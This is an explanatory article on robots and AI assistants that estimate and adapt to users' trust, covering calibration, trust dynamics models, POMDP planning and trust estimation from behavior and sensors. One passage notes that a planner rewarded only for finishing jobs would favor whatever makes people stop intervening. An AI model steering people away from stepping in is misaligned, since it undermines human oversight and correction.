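# AI systems that estimate and adapt to their users' trust

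## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Some robots and AI assistants continually estimate how much their user trusts them and adjust their behavior in response. These are trust-adaptive systems. For example, a robot might start with the easy part of a job when it estimates that trust is low, and a diagnostic assistant might add reasons against its own recommendation when it estimates that trust is high. Research on these systems draws on robotics, psychology and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

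Systems that estimate and adapt to users' trust are built because people sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Both cases appear in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust many later researchers have adopted.

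### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust here means a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the observable act of following the system's advice or letting it do the work. Reliability is how often the system is right or succeeds at its task, so it is a property of the system alone.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the automation shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the automation, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this, so trust can be high while reliance is low. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

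In the reverse case, a person doubts a chatbot's answer but accepts it because she doesn't have enough attention left to check it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits on time and attention can lead people to use a model's output unchecked even when they aren't particularly inclined to trust it. A system that infers trust directly from behavior can therefore go wrong in both cases, for example by reassuring the operator, who only needed ten more seconds.

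Researchers differ on whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, combines the two views. In its account, a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust between people and robots. Ten gave no definition of trust, and six used Lee and See's. Two experiments on trust may therefore have measured different things.

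Propensity to trust is a trait, a person's general willingness to trust any new machine. It matters most at the start, when the person has little else to go on, and less as they gain experience. It is also a poor predictor of who will trust wrongly. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of the failures of a system with constant reliability, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, tentatively, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine in front of them. A trust-adaptive system therefore can't rely on an initial personality questionnaire and has to track trust as it changes.

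### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe two properties that a single average doesn't show, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes more reliable automation from less reliable automation. If a controller's reliability improves from 60% to 95% and the operator's trust rating moves by only half a point out of ten, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. People's trust can show some specificity. In laboratory studies from the 1990s, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

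Over-reliance and under-reliance are errors of behavior. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured both. In one experiment, doctors diagnosed a case alone, saw a simulated AI assistant's diagnosis and a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. Afterwards they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

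The researchers looked only at cases in which the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the assistant's. The over-reliance rate is how often doctors switched to the assistant's diagnosis when it was wrong, and the under-reliance rate is how often they did not switch when it was right. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The study had only 20 doctors in each condition and did not set their trust at random, so these figures are stronger evidence that trust and errors are correlated than that one causes the other.

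Getting trust to the right level doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, for example, that a system is right 70% of the time on each of two equally common kinds of case, A and B. The person working alone is right 80% of the time on A and 60% on B.

| What the person does | Right on A | Right on B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the system | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Never relies on it | 80% | 60% | 70% |
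| Relies on it only for B | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Relies on it only for A | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The person's trust could be perfectly calibrated in every row. She could correctly believe that the system is right 70% of the time on both kinds of case, and the team's accuracy could still be anywhere from 65% to 75%. If she always relies on the system, or never does, the team is right 70% of the time. In the last two rows she relies on it equally often, yet the team's accuracy differs by ten points. She also needs an accurate sense of where her own judgment is weaker than the system's. Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray found in 1994 that operators' choice between manual and automatic control depends on how their self-confidence compares with their trust. They leaned toward manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and toward the automatic controller when their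 self-confidence was low.

Even the best rule in the table produces some over-reliance. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the person's errors are independent of the system's. If she follows the system on 100 cases of kind B, she gets 28 right that she would have got wrong alone, and 18 wrong that she would have got right. Those 18 count as over-reliance, even though following the system on B was the right choice given what she could know. An over-reliance rate above zero therefore does not prove that trust was misplaced.

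### Trust as something that changes over time

The idea that operators' trust needs calibrating goes back to Bonnie Muir's work in the 1980s. Muir applied a theory of trust between romantic partners to machines and predicted that trust would rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. In experiments published in 1996, she and Moray found the reverse order, with faith first. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it do anything, so they could judge only its purpose. The same experiments showed that an automated system's worst behavior weighs heavily on trust, and that a small fault with unpredictable results can hurt trust more than a large constant error.

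John Lee, later the co-author of the 2004 review, and Moray put the change in trust into an equation in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes their task: participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale. Lee and Moray then fitted an autoregressive time-series model, which predicts a quantity partly from its own previous value. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives the part that concerns performance:

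Trust(t) = φ₁ · Trust(t−1) + A₁ · Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ · Performance(t−1)

Here t is the trial number, performance is the plant's output, and φ₁, φ₂ and A₁ are constants estimated from the data. The full model also includes the occurrence of faults.

The term φ₁ · Trust(t−1) gives trust inertia, so trust recovers only gradually after a fault. If φ₁ were 0.7 and a fault lowered trust by two points, then, leaving the other terms aside, trust would still be 1.4 points lower on the next trial than without the fault, and about one point lower on the trial after that. In 1994, Lee and Moray modeled reliance with an equation of the same family, which accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of use.

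The ratings behind the 1992 model may have been tied more closely to performance than ordinary trust would be, because participants were told to judge the plant by criteria that included its predictability and dependability. The model is also linear, so its predictions can fall outside the rating scale, which *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) lists among the reasons for preferring a newer model. Still, an equation of this kind lets a machine compute an estimate of trust, which is where trust-adaptive systems start.

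### What a trust-adaptive system does

Such a system works in three steps, which it repeats as the interaction goes on.

1. It estimates the person's current trust, from a rating, from behavior or from other signals.
2. It predicts how that level of trust will affect what the person does next, for instance how likely she is to accept a recommendation.
3. It chooses an action in light of the prediction: explain more, slow the person down, take over a task or hand one back.

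Srinivasan and Thomason tested a simple trust-adaptive assistant that used the user's trust rating from the previous case as its estimate of current trust. They expected low trust to cause under-reliance and high trust to cause over-reliance, so the assistant showed reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Estimating trust is the hard step. When they tried to infer it from features of the interaction instead of asking users, their methods could not accurately identify when trust was low or high.

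A system that is merely designed to be trusted takes none of these steps. Its makers choose its features once, for everyone. Some features raise trust regardless of what the system can do. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colors and a balanced layout made people trust an interface more, and a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. Their advice is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and they recommend showing the automation's past performance and simplifying its algorithms. That is good advice, but doctors who trust the system too much would still see the same screen as doctors who trust it too little.

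The same screen can also lead two people to opposite habits. An operator who starts out slightly wary runs the pump by hand, never sees the automatic controller work, and has no reason to become less wary. A slightly more trusting colleague switches the controller on, watches it succeed and trusts it more. Lee and See argue that small initial differences can grow this way because operators cannot observe this kind of automation without relying on it. A fixed design cannot detect which kind of operator is using it.

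Some systems change their behavior without adapting to users' trust. In a 1996 flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy handed an automated engine-monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes, which substantially improved their detection of later automation failures. The timing of the handover didn't depend on any estimate of participants' trust.

### Belief, reward, policy and the POMDP

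More elaborate trust-adaptive systems treat the choice of action as a planning problem. For example, suppose a robot works beside a person whose trust in it is either high or low. The robot's sensors cannot detect trust directly, so trust is a **hidden state**, but they can detect whether the person lets the robot carry on or stops it. A **trust-behavior model** gives the probability of each response at each level of trust. In this example, using invented numbers, a person with high trust lets the robot carry on 90% of the time and a person with low trust does so 40% of the time.

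The robot's **belief** is the set of probabilities its software assigns to the possible hidden states. **Bayesian updating** revises those probabilities after an observation by multiplying each one by how likely the observation would be in that state, then rescaling them to add up to 100%. Suppose the belief starts at 50% for high trust and 50% for low. If the person lets the robot carry on, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for high trust and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for low trust, so the belief in high trust rises to 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%. If the person stops the robot, it falls to 0.05 / 0.35, or 14%.

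Trust itself also changes. If each success turns low trust into high trust one time in five, then the belief rises from 69% to about 75% after the robot finishes the job. This second rule is a trust dynamics model, and Lee and Moray's equation is an early related model. If a person stops the robot only because she is in a hurry, the belief falls to the same 14%, unless the model includes haste as a separate cause.

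A **reward** is a number that the designers attach to outcomes. In this example, finishing a job is worth 10, and explaining beforehand subtracts 2 for lost time. An explanation raises the chance that a person with low trust lets the robot carry on from 40% to 70%, but for a person with high trust the chance stays at 90%. If b is the robot's belief that the person has high trust, the expected reward is 4 + 5b without an explanation and 5 + 2b with one, and the two are equal at b = 1/3. A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy here for a single job is to explain whenever b is below one third, so the robot explains when b is 14% and starts work without explaining when b is 75%.

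A **POMDP** (partially observable Markov decision process) combines these pieces to model a long series of decisions. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, the probabilities of each observation in each state, and the rewards. "Partially observable" means that some of the state is hidden. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving a POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole series, which can differ from choosing the best action for each job alone. An explanation that slightly lowers the reward now may increase the total if it raises trust for the next ten jobs. An action may also be useful because the person's response reveals how much she trusts the robot. The trust-POMDP, a planner for a table-clearing robot, works this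 way.

The planner's behavior then depends on its reward. In the example, the reward is 10 whenever the robot finishes, whether or not the person was right to want it stopped, so a planner that maximizes it will favor whatever makes people step aside. Researchers disagree about whether the reward should favor greater trust, better team results or trust that matches the system's reliability.

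## How models represent the rise and fall of trust

A robot that plans around trust needs a trust dynamics model, a rule that computes the next level of trust from the current level and the latest event. Most researchers use a linear equation with random noise, a few trust levels with probabilities of moving between them, or a running count of good and bad experiences. These rules can give different results for the same history, for example on whether an early failure or a late one leaves trust lower in the end.

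### A linear rule with noise

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built the table-clearing planner around this rule:

Trust(t+1) = a · Trust(t) + b + noise

The values of a and b and the typical size of the noise depend on whether the robot just succeeded, the robot just failed, or the person stepped in. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), which is why the model is called linear-Gaussian. Trust runs from 1 to 7. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is always 0.8 and b is 1.3 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. A person whose trust is 4 then moves to 4.5 after a success and to 3.4 after a failure. A person whose trust is 6 gains only 0.1 from a success and loses 1 point from a failure.

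The model treats a questionnaire score as a noisy reading of a trust level that nobody observes directly. Chen and colleagues estimated its constants from the ratings of 222 online participants, who watched videos of a robot picking up objects and rated their trust again after each one.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, point out that a linear model with the same coefficients for good and bad performance responds to both equally strongly. Such a model can't describe people who lose trust quickly and gain it slowly. The paper's model uses one set of coefficients when performance is above a threshold and another when it is below. It also weakens the effect of performance near the ends of the trust scale, so that the estimate stays within the scale.

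### Moving between a few levels

A **hidden Markov model with inputs** replaces the continuous scale with a few trust levels. Its inputs are events, such as a failure, that change the probability of switching between levels.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) estimated such a model with two levels of trust, high and low. In a simulated hospital, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine on its own or steered it themselves, and also had to do a counting task. The robot succeeded in about three-quarters of deliveries. After each failure, it displayed one of four kinds of message.

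| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a denial of fault | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Person steers the robot herself | 14% | 0% |

If the probability of high trust is 60%, a success raises it to 68% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.21). A failure followed by an apology lowers it to 42%.

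These figures come from 16 people, so the ranking of the messages is tentative. The last row is the least certain because participants with high trust almost never steered the robot themselves, which left few cases for estimating what happens when they do. Steering may also be a sign that trust had already fallen, which is close to how Mangalindan and colleagues interpret it.

The estimation procedure only finds two hidden states that explain people's choices, so labeling them as levels of trust also needs support. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial, and the model's probability of high trust rose with the rating along an S-shaped curve, from about 16% at a rating of 3 to 89% at a rating of 8. *When To Seek Help* (2024) reports a curve of the same shape for a shelf-clearing task.

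### Counting good and bad experience

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang proposed the third kind of rule in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Their model keeps two totals, α for good experience and β for bad. Trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. The predicted level is its mean:

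Trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds a fixed amount w_s to α, the total of good experience, and a failure adds a fixed amount w_f to β, the total of bad experience. The model therefore describes each person with four numbers, the starting values of α and β and the two weights. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reuses the model but labels the totals inconsistently. Trust in that paper is still best read as good experience divided by total experience.

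Suppose a person starts with 100 units of good experience and 50 of bad, which gives her a trust of 100/150, or 0.67. If a success adds 10 good units, trust rises to 110/160, or 0.69. If a failure adds 20 bad units instead, trust falls to 100/170, or 0.59. The totals also determine how firmly a person holds her opinion. Someone who starts with 10 good units and 5 bad ones also has a trust of 0.67, but the same failure lowers it to 10/35, or 0.29.

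Guo and Yang chose this form to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments: continuity, the greater weight of failures, and stabilization.

**Continuity** means that present trust depends heavily on trust a moment earlier. The Beta model represents this by keeping running totals that each event adds to. The evidence comes from Lee and Moray's pasteurization experiment, in which trust recovered only gradually after a fault.

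The second regularity, **negativity bias**, is that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment in which 75 people took 40 memory tests, picking which of two pictures they had seen before. An automated aid recommended an answer, and each person then gave a final answer, learned whether it was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Right recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Failures were rare in earlier studies, but here the aid was wrong in up to 30% of trials, so the effect does not depend on failures being rare.

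Surprise may explain part of this asymmetry. In the Beta model, if failures and successes have equal weight, a failure still lowers trust α/β times as much as a success raises it. At a trust of 0.7 that ratio is 2.3, because someone who expects success learns more from a failure. In the memory experiment, comparisons that held the person's own answers constant gave ratios of about 2.6 and 3.1, and average trust at the end was between 57 and 82. High expectations could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it, since Guo and Yang found that the failure weight w_f exceeded the success weight w_s for most of the 39 people whose ratings they modeled.

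**Stabilization** means that trust settles down as a person gains experience with the same system. In the Beta model, each new event is a smaller share of a growing total. If the robot's reliability is a constant r, trust approaches

r · w_s / (r · w_s + (1 − r) · w_f)

This equals r if successes and failures weigh the same and is lower than r if failures weigh more. The table compares the formula's values, with failures weighing double as in the example, with the average ratings after 40 trials of the memory experiment.

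| Reliability | Long-run trust in the Beta model | Average rating after 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54 | 57 |
| 80% | 67 | 74 |
| 90% | 82 | 82 |

The weights here are not fitted to that experiment, individual ratings varied widely, and a person who gives a rating of 74 isn't saying that the aid is right 74% of the time. Even so, the formula implies that someone who watches every success and failure can end up trusting a system less than its reliability warrants.

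The evidence for stabilization is an earlier experiment with simulated drones, in which average trust leveled off. Guo and Yang tested their model on the trust ratings of 39 participants from that experiment. Most of these participants' ratings fluctuated at first and then settled over 100 trials. The model's predictions had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type.

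The growing totals also make early outcomes matter more than later ones. In the example, a first failure lowers the trust estimate by 0.08. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the totals are 1,000 and 250, and one more failure lowers the estimate by only about 0.01. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and others in which early robot failures led to much lower trust than later ones did.

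The Beta model captures only part of this effect. Its final estimate depends on the number of successes and failures but not their order, so an early failure and a late one leave trust at the same level at the end of the session. The linear example and the two-level model predict the opposite of a lasting first impression. A late failure leaves trust lower at the end than an early one because fewer successes follow to repair it. An early failure could still do lasting harm if the person stops using the system and never sees it work.

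### From trust to reliance

A trust dynamics model estimates an attitude. To predict what the person will do, a planner also needs a trust-behavior model. Chen and colleagues used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a trust level into a probability of relying on the robot. A common form is

P(rely) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · (Trust − c)))

Here c is the trust level at which the person is equally likely to rely on the robot or not, and k sets how steep the curve is. With c = 4 and k = 1.5 on a seven-point scale, the probability that the person relies on the robot is 18% at a trust level of 3 and 82% at 5. A one-point change in trust affects this probability most near the middle of the curve.

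The turning point should depend on the possible gains and losses. In the table-clearing task, the team gains 3 points if the robot clears the wine glass, loses 9 if the robot drops it, and gets none if the person steps in. Leaving the glass to the robot is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. Dropping a sealed bottle carries no penalty, so letting the robot try is worthwhile at any chance of success.

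The model must also specify what a person does when she doesn't rely on the system. Most researchers assume **disuse**, in which a distrustful person ignores the advice and acts on her own judgment. Guo and colleagues used simulation to compare this assumption with a model in which a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

The delivery experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of disuse. Participants in the low-trust state still sent the robot alone in 51% of simple deliveries and 46% of complex ones, about half the rates in the high-trust state (100% and 91%).

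A curve that predicts reliance well may still describe poor choices. In the same experiment, a successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering it by hand earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, less than steering it. The participants the model classed as high-trust were therefore choosing the option with the lower average score nearly every time, unless they valued not having to steer.

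### When trust does not follow performance

All these rules treat the system's performance as the main cause of changes in trust. Guo and Yang assume that each task clearly succeeds or fails, that the person learns the result at once, and that the system's reliability stays constant. The second assumption often fails in conversations with AI assistants, because people tend to ask about things they can't check.

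Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated an AI assistant's performance from feedback about that performance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with the assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

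In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

The third experiment assigned feedback at random. Its last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

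| Third experiment | Switched, assistant previously always right | Switched, assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, so without feedback there was no sign that four wrong answers in a row made people more cautious. People did notice some of the errors, though. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, participants gave in to the always-wrong assistant 53% of the time and to the always-right one 83% of the time.

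The Beta model can account for this result if it is updated only with the outcomes the person saw. Without feedback she sees no successes or failures, so the totals and the trust estimate don't change. If a system instead updated the model from its own error log, four failures would lower the trust estimate in the example from 0.67 to 0.43, even though the person kept relying on the assistant as much as before.

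Reliance on AI assistants also tends to start high. In the fourth experiment, participants received feedback and talked either to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, or to another person. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisor persuaded 50%. Over all five conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant, the figures were 83% and 65%. After four right answers, GPT-5's rate was 90%. This was not significantly higher than at the start, although an exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often its claims were true suggested a rise. After two right answers and two wrong ones, its rate was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting these assistants and lose that trust when they see errors.

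The experiments measured persuasion over five short conversations with an assistant instructed to be as convincing as possible, and the first three experiments used psychology students. The experiments don't show whether months of use would teach people more.

Even with prompt feedback, many people don't adjust smoothly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI's answer was right and then stated how likely it was to be right in future. They compared the reports with a benchmark:

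Expected accuracy = (S · p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here p₀ is the person's initial expectation and S is how many trials' worth of evidence it counts for. This is the Beta model with both weights set to 1. Under this model, a person who starts at 70% with S = 10 would move to 64% after one failure. But 67.3% of the reports did not change after feedback, and changes were more likely when the outcome was further from what the person expected.

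Biswas and colleagues suggest predicting first whether a person's reported trust changes and then by how much. They caution that an unchanged report may hide a small change in trust that the person didn't bother to enter. A model that fits average trust closely may still describe few individual changes accurately.

People also differ in the pattern their trust follows. Guo and Yang sorted the 39 participants into three groups. The trust of Bayesian decision makers roughly followed the Beta model, that of oscillators kept swinging, and that of disbelievers stayed low whatever the drones did. The Beta model describes oscillators poorly whatever weights it uses. Williams and colleagues propose separate parameters for clusters of similar people, as a compromise between one rule for everybody and one for each person.

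Finally, trust can depend on motives. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman based trust on ability, integrity and benevolence, but Chen and colleagues keep only ability because they assume people won't expect a robot with the same goal to deceive them. That is plausible for clearing a table, but the always-wrong assistant was instructed to mislead. Participants who received feedback rated the likelihood that its false statements were honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that they were deliberate at 5.9. An honest mistake about physics is weak evidence about an assistant's advice on probability, whereas an intention to mislead is a reason to doubt all its advice. The Beta model adds the same 20 bad units whether the errors are honest or deliberate.

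## Estimating a person's trust from behavior, body signals and conversation

A trust dynamics model predicts how a person's trust will change after each success or failure, but the prediction drifts from their actual trust unless the system corrects it with evidence. The most readily available evidence is whether the person accepts the system's advice.

### One step of inference

In an invented example, a diagnostic assistant initially estimates a 0.5 probability that a person's trust is high. She accepts its advice with probability 0.9 if her trust is high and 0.5 if it is low.

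| Her response | Product for high trust | Product for low trust | New belief in high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64 |
| Rejects | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17 |

A rejection changes the system's estimate more than an acceptance does, because people with high trust rarely reject advice, while people with low trust often accept it. The odds of high trust (its probability divided by the probability of low trust) are multiplied by 1.8 with each acceptance and fall to a fifth with each rejection. If the person's trust hasn't changed, it takes almost three acceptances to cancel one rejection.

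Fitted probabilities can be similar to these. In the hospital experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, participants with high trust nearly always sent the robot alone, and those with low trust did so about half the time. Steering by hand is therefore strong evidence of low trust on a complex delivery, and conclusive evidence on a simple one, where people with high trust never steer in the model. Data from 16 people can't justify that certainty. If a participant steered once out of boredom on a simple delivery, the model would set the probability of high trust to zero.

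The estimate also depends on the starting belief. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that participants began with low trust 94% of the time, which they attributed to the participants' age and to failures during the practice trials. With this starting belief, a decision to send the robot on a complex delivery raises the estimated probability of high trust only from 6% to 11%.

### Why following advice is ambiguous evidence

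People often accept advice because they had already reached the same answer. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, users whose first answer matched the assistant's almost always kept it, so the researchers counted only the cases where the two answers differed. An assistant that never learns the person's first answer can't separate these cases, and its trust estimate will rise whenever it works with someone who happens to agree with it.

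People also accept advice because they are tired or busy. Suppose the person in the example is in a hurry and accepts 95% of the advice regardless of how much she trusts the system. Her acceptances then carry no information about trust, and the belief should stay at 0.5. Software that ignores haste multiplies the odds of high trust by 1.8 after each acceptance. After ten acceptances, the odds are 357 to 1, and the belief in high trust is 99.7%. More data makes this error worse because haste, which the software doesn't model, affects every acceptance.

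Adding haste to the model as a second hidden state doesn't help much by itself. A trusting person accepts 90% of the time and a hurried one 95%, so their records look nearly the same. The system needs some other observation to separate the two, such as how long the person spent reading or how well they are doing on a second task. The distinction matters because extra reasons for doubt may help someone who trusts too much, but someone short of time may just skip them.

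Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to calling any of this trust. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, they draw on sociology to argue that trust between people involves commitment on both sides, the possibility of betrayal, and a willingness to let the other person be the judge. A robot can disappoint someone but can't betray her. In their terms, a person who uses a robot because it usually works, but keeps the final judgment about it, is relying on it rather than trusting it, and much of robotics research has studied this kind of reliance. The objection changes little for a planner that only needs to predict whether she will step in, but it weakens the idea that predicting this well means measuring an attitude. Wacquez and colleagues propose a broader notion of trust as a way of engaging with a situation without much reflection, and they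 want models that include nonverbal cues as well as performance.

### OPTIMo

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), published in 2015, combines several kinds of evidence to estimate how much a person trusts a robot that they supervise and sometimes take over from. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables that repeats at every time step, with probabilities for how each variable affects others. Trust is the hidden variable, and *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists the four observations connected to it.

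| Observation | Possible values | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's task performance | 0 or 1 | Shifts the predicted level of trust |
| Intervention by the person | 0 or 1 | Suggests low trust |
| Reported change in trust | −1, 0 or +1 | Gives the direction of change |
| Trust rating | 0 to 1 | Gives the level itself |

At each step, the software predicts the person's trust from its previous estimate and the robot's performance, then corrects the prediction using what the person did or reported. Trust ratings are the most informative observations, but they interrupt the person, so she gives them only occasionally. Between ratings, the software relies on the robot's performance and the person's interventions.

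Xu and Dudek trained a separate copy of OPTIMo on each person's experience. The same intervention can therefore affect the trust estimate much more for someone who rarely steps in than for someone who does it constantly. They tested the model on data from a large group of roboticists and reported that it was more accurate and more responsive than several earlier trust models. But roboticists understand why robots fail better than most people do, so the result may not hold for users such as warehouse supervisors. Xu later devised a strategy for robots to regain lost trust and tested trust-seeking robots, including aerial drones and swimming robots.

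*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) calls OPTIMo "performance-centric" and combines it with an equation like Lee and Moray's, so that the estimate also depends on the person's performance and on joint faults of the person and robot. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) argues that dynamic Bayesian networks such as OPTIMo do not explain mathematically how trust settles as someone keeps working with the same robot, and uses a Beta distribution instead.

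A Beta distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is. A person with 100 good and 50 bad units of experience has the same average trust as a person with 10 good and 5 bad, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.04 for the first and 0.12 for the second. A robot could reasonably ask the second person for a rating before changing its behavior, and not ask the first.

How often a system can ask users to rate their trust depends on the task. Williams and colleagues warn that frequent or demanding self-reports disrupt the work. They propose replacing surveys at fixed intervals with event-triggered sampling, in which the system takes a new reading only when the error since the last one passes a set threshold. To reduce the number of ratings needed from each new user, they also used data from 51 people directing a simulated search for survivors. They estimated how strongly each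 person's earlier trust carried over after good and after bad performance, and grouped people into clusters by these estimates. After assigning a new user to a cluster, the system can use that cluster's average parameters.

In a question-and-answer task, asking users to rate their trust seems to have little effect on their performance. Srinivasan and Thomason found that users who rated their trust after every question got 61.9% of final answers right, compared with 60.2% for users who never did. Their over-reliance rates were 34.8% and 37.2%, respectively. A person flying several drones has less time to give such ratings.

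### Body signals and movement

Body sensors could in principle track trust without asking the person any questions. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp, and skin conductance sensors detect small changes in sweating. *TIP* (2023), a paper on trust in teams of several people and several robots, describes earlier work in which Hu and colleagues used both signals to classify a person as trusting or distrusting. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar EEG method for construction workers, by Shayesteh and colleagues (2022), highly effective. Campagna had also tried facial expressions and body motion, separately, as inputs for estimating trust in a robot that handles chemicals.

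It is hard to know what such a classifier has learned. People sweat more with many kinds of arousal, such as from effort or a sudden noise. If researchers produce distrust by making a machine fail, the classifier may learn to detect surprise at the failure, which people who trust the machine also feel. Signals also differ from one person to the next. A classifier trained on half of someone's recording and tested on the other half can use patterns specific to that person, so testing it on people who are not in the training data is more informative. Legal limits on sensing people's bodies are a separate obstacle.

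Campagna and colleagues made the best-documented recent attempt, which relies on movement. Fourteen students and research staff each held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. Each person did the task 16 times while software varied how long the arm took (5 to 10 seconds), how far it kept from the body and how high it poured. After each repetition from the second on, the person chose whether the newest robot motion or their favorite so far did more to promote trust. That gave 15 choices per person and 210 in all.

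The researchers computed seven indicators. Five describe the person:

- how much she attends to the arm
- how much she attends to the task area
- how far her head moves from its starting position
- how closely the speed of her hand matches the arm's
- how long she takes to react when the arm starts

The other two are the smoothness and curvature of the arm's path. The attention measures estimate gaze from the direction of the head, without an eye tracker. The team dropped attention to the arm because it overlapped with attention to the task. A combination of three standard machine-learning classifiers then predicted each choice from the differences in the remaining indicators, and was right 84.07% of the time.

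That figure probably overstates how well the method works. Because 210 real choices were too few, the researchers generated 630 synthetic ones, labeled each by majority vote of its five nearest real neighbors, and then added more to balance the two classes. As the paper describes it, they split the data for training and testing only after these steps, so most test cases would be synthetic, with labels that partly came from real cases in the training set. They also split the data without regard to who made each choice, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would work for someone other than the 14 participants.

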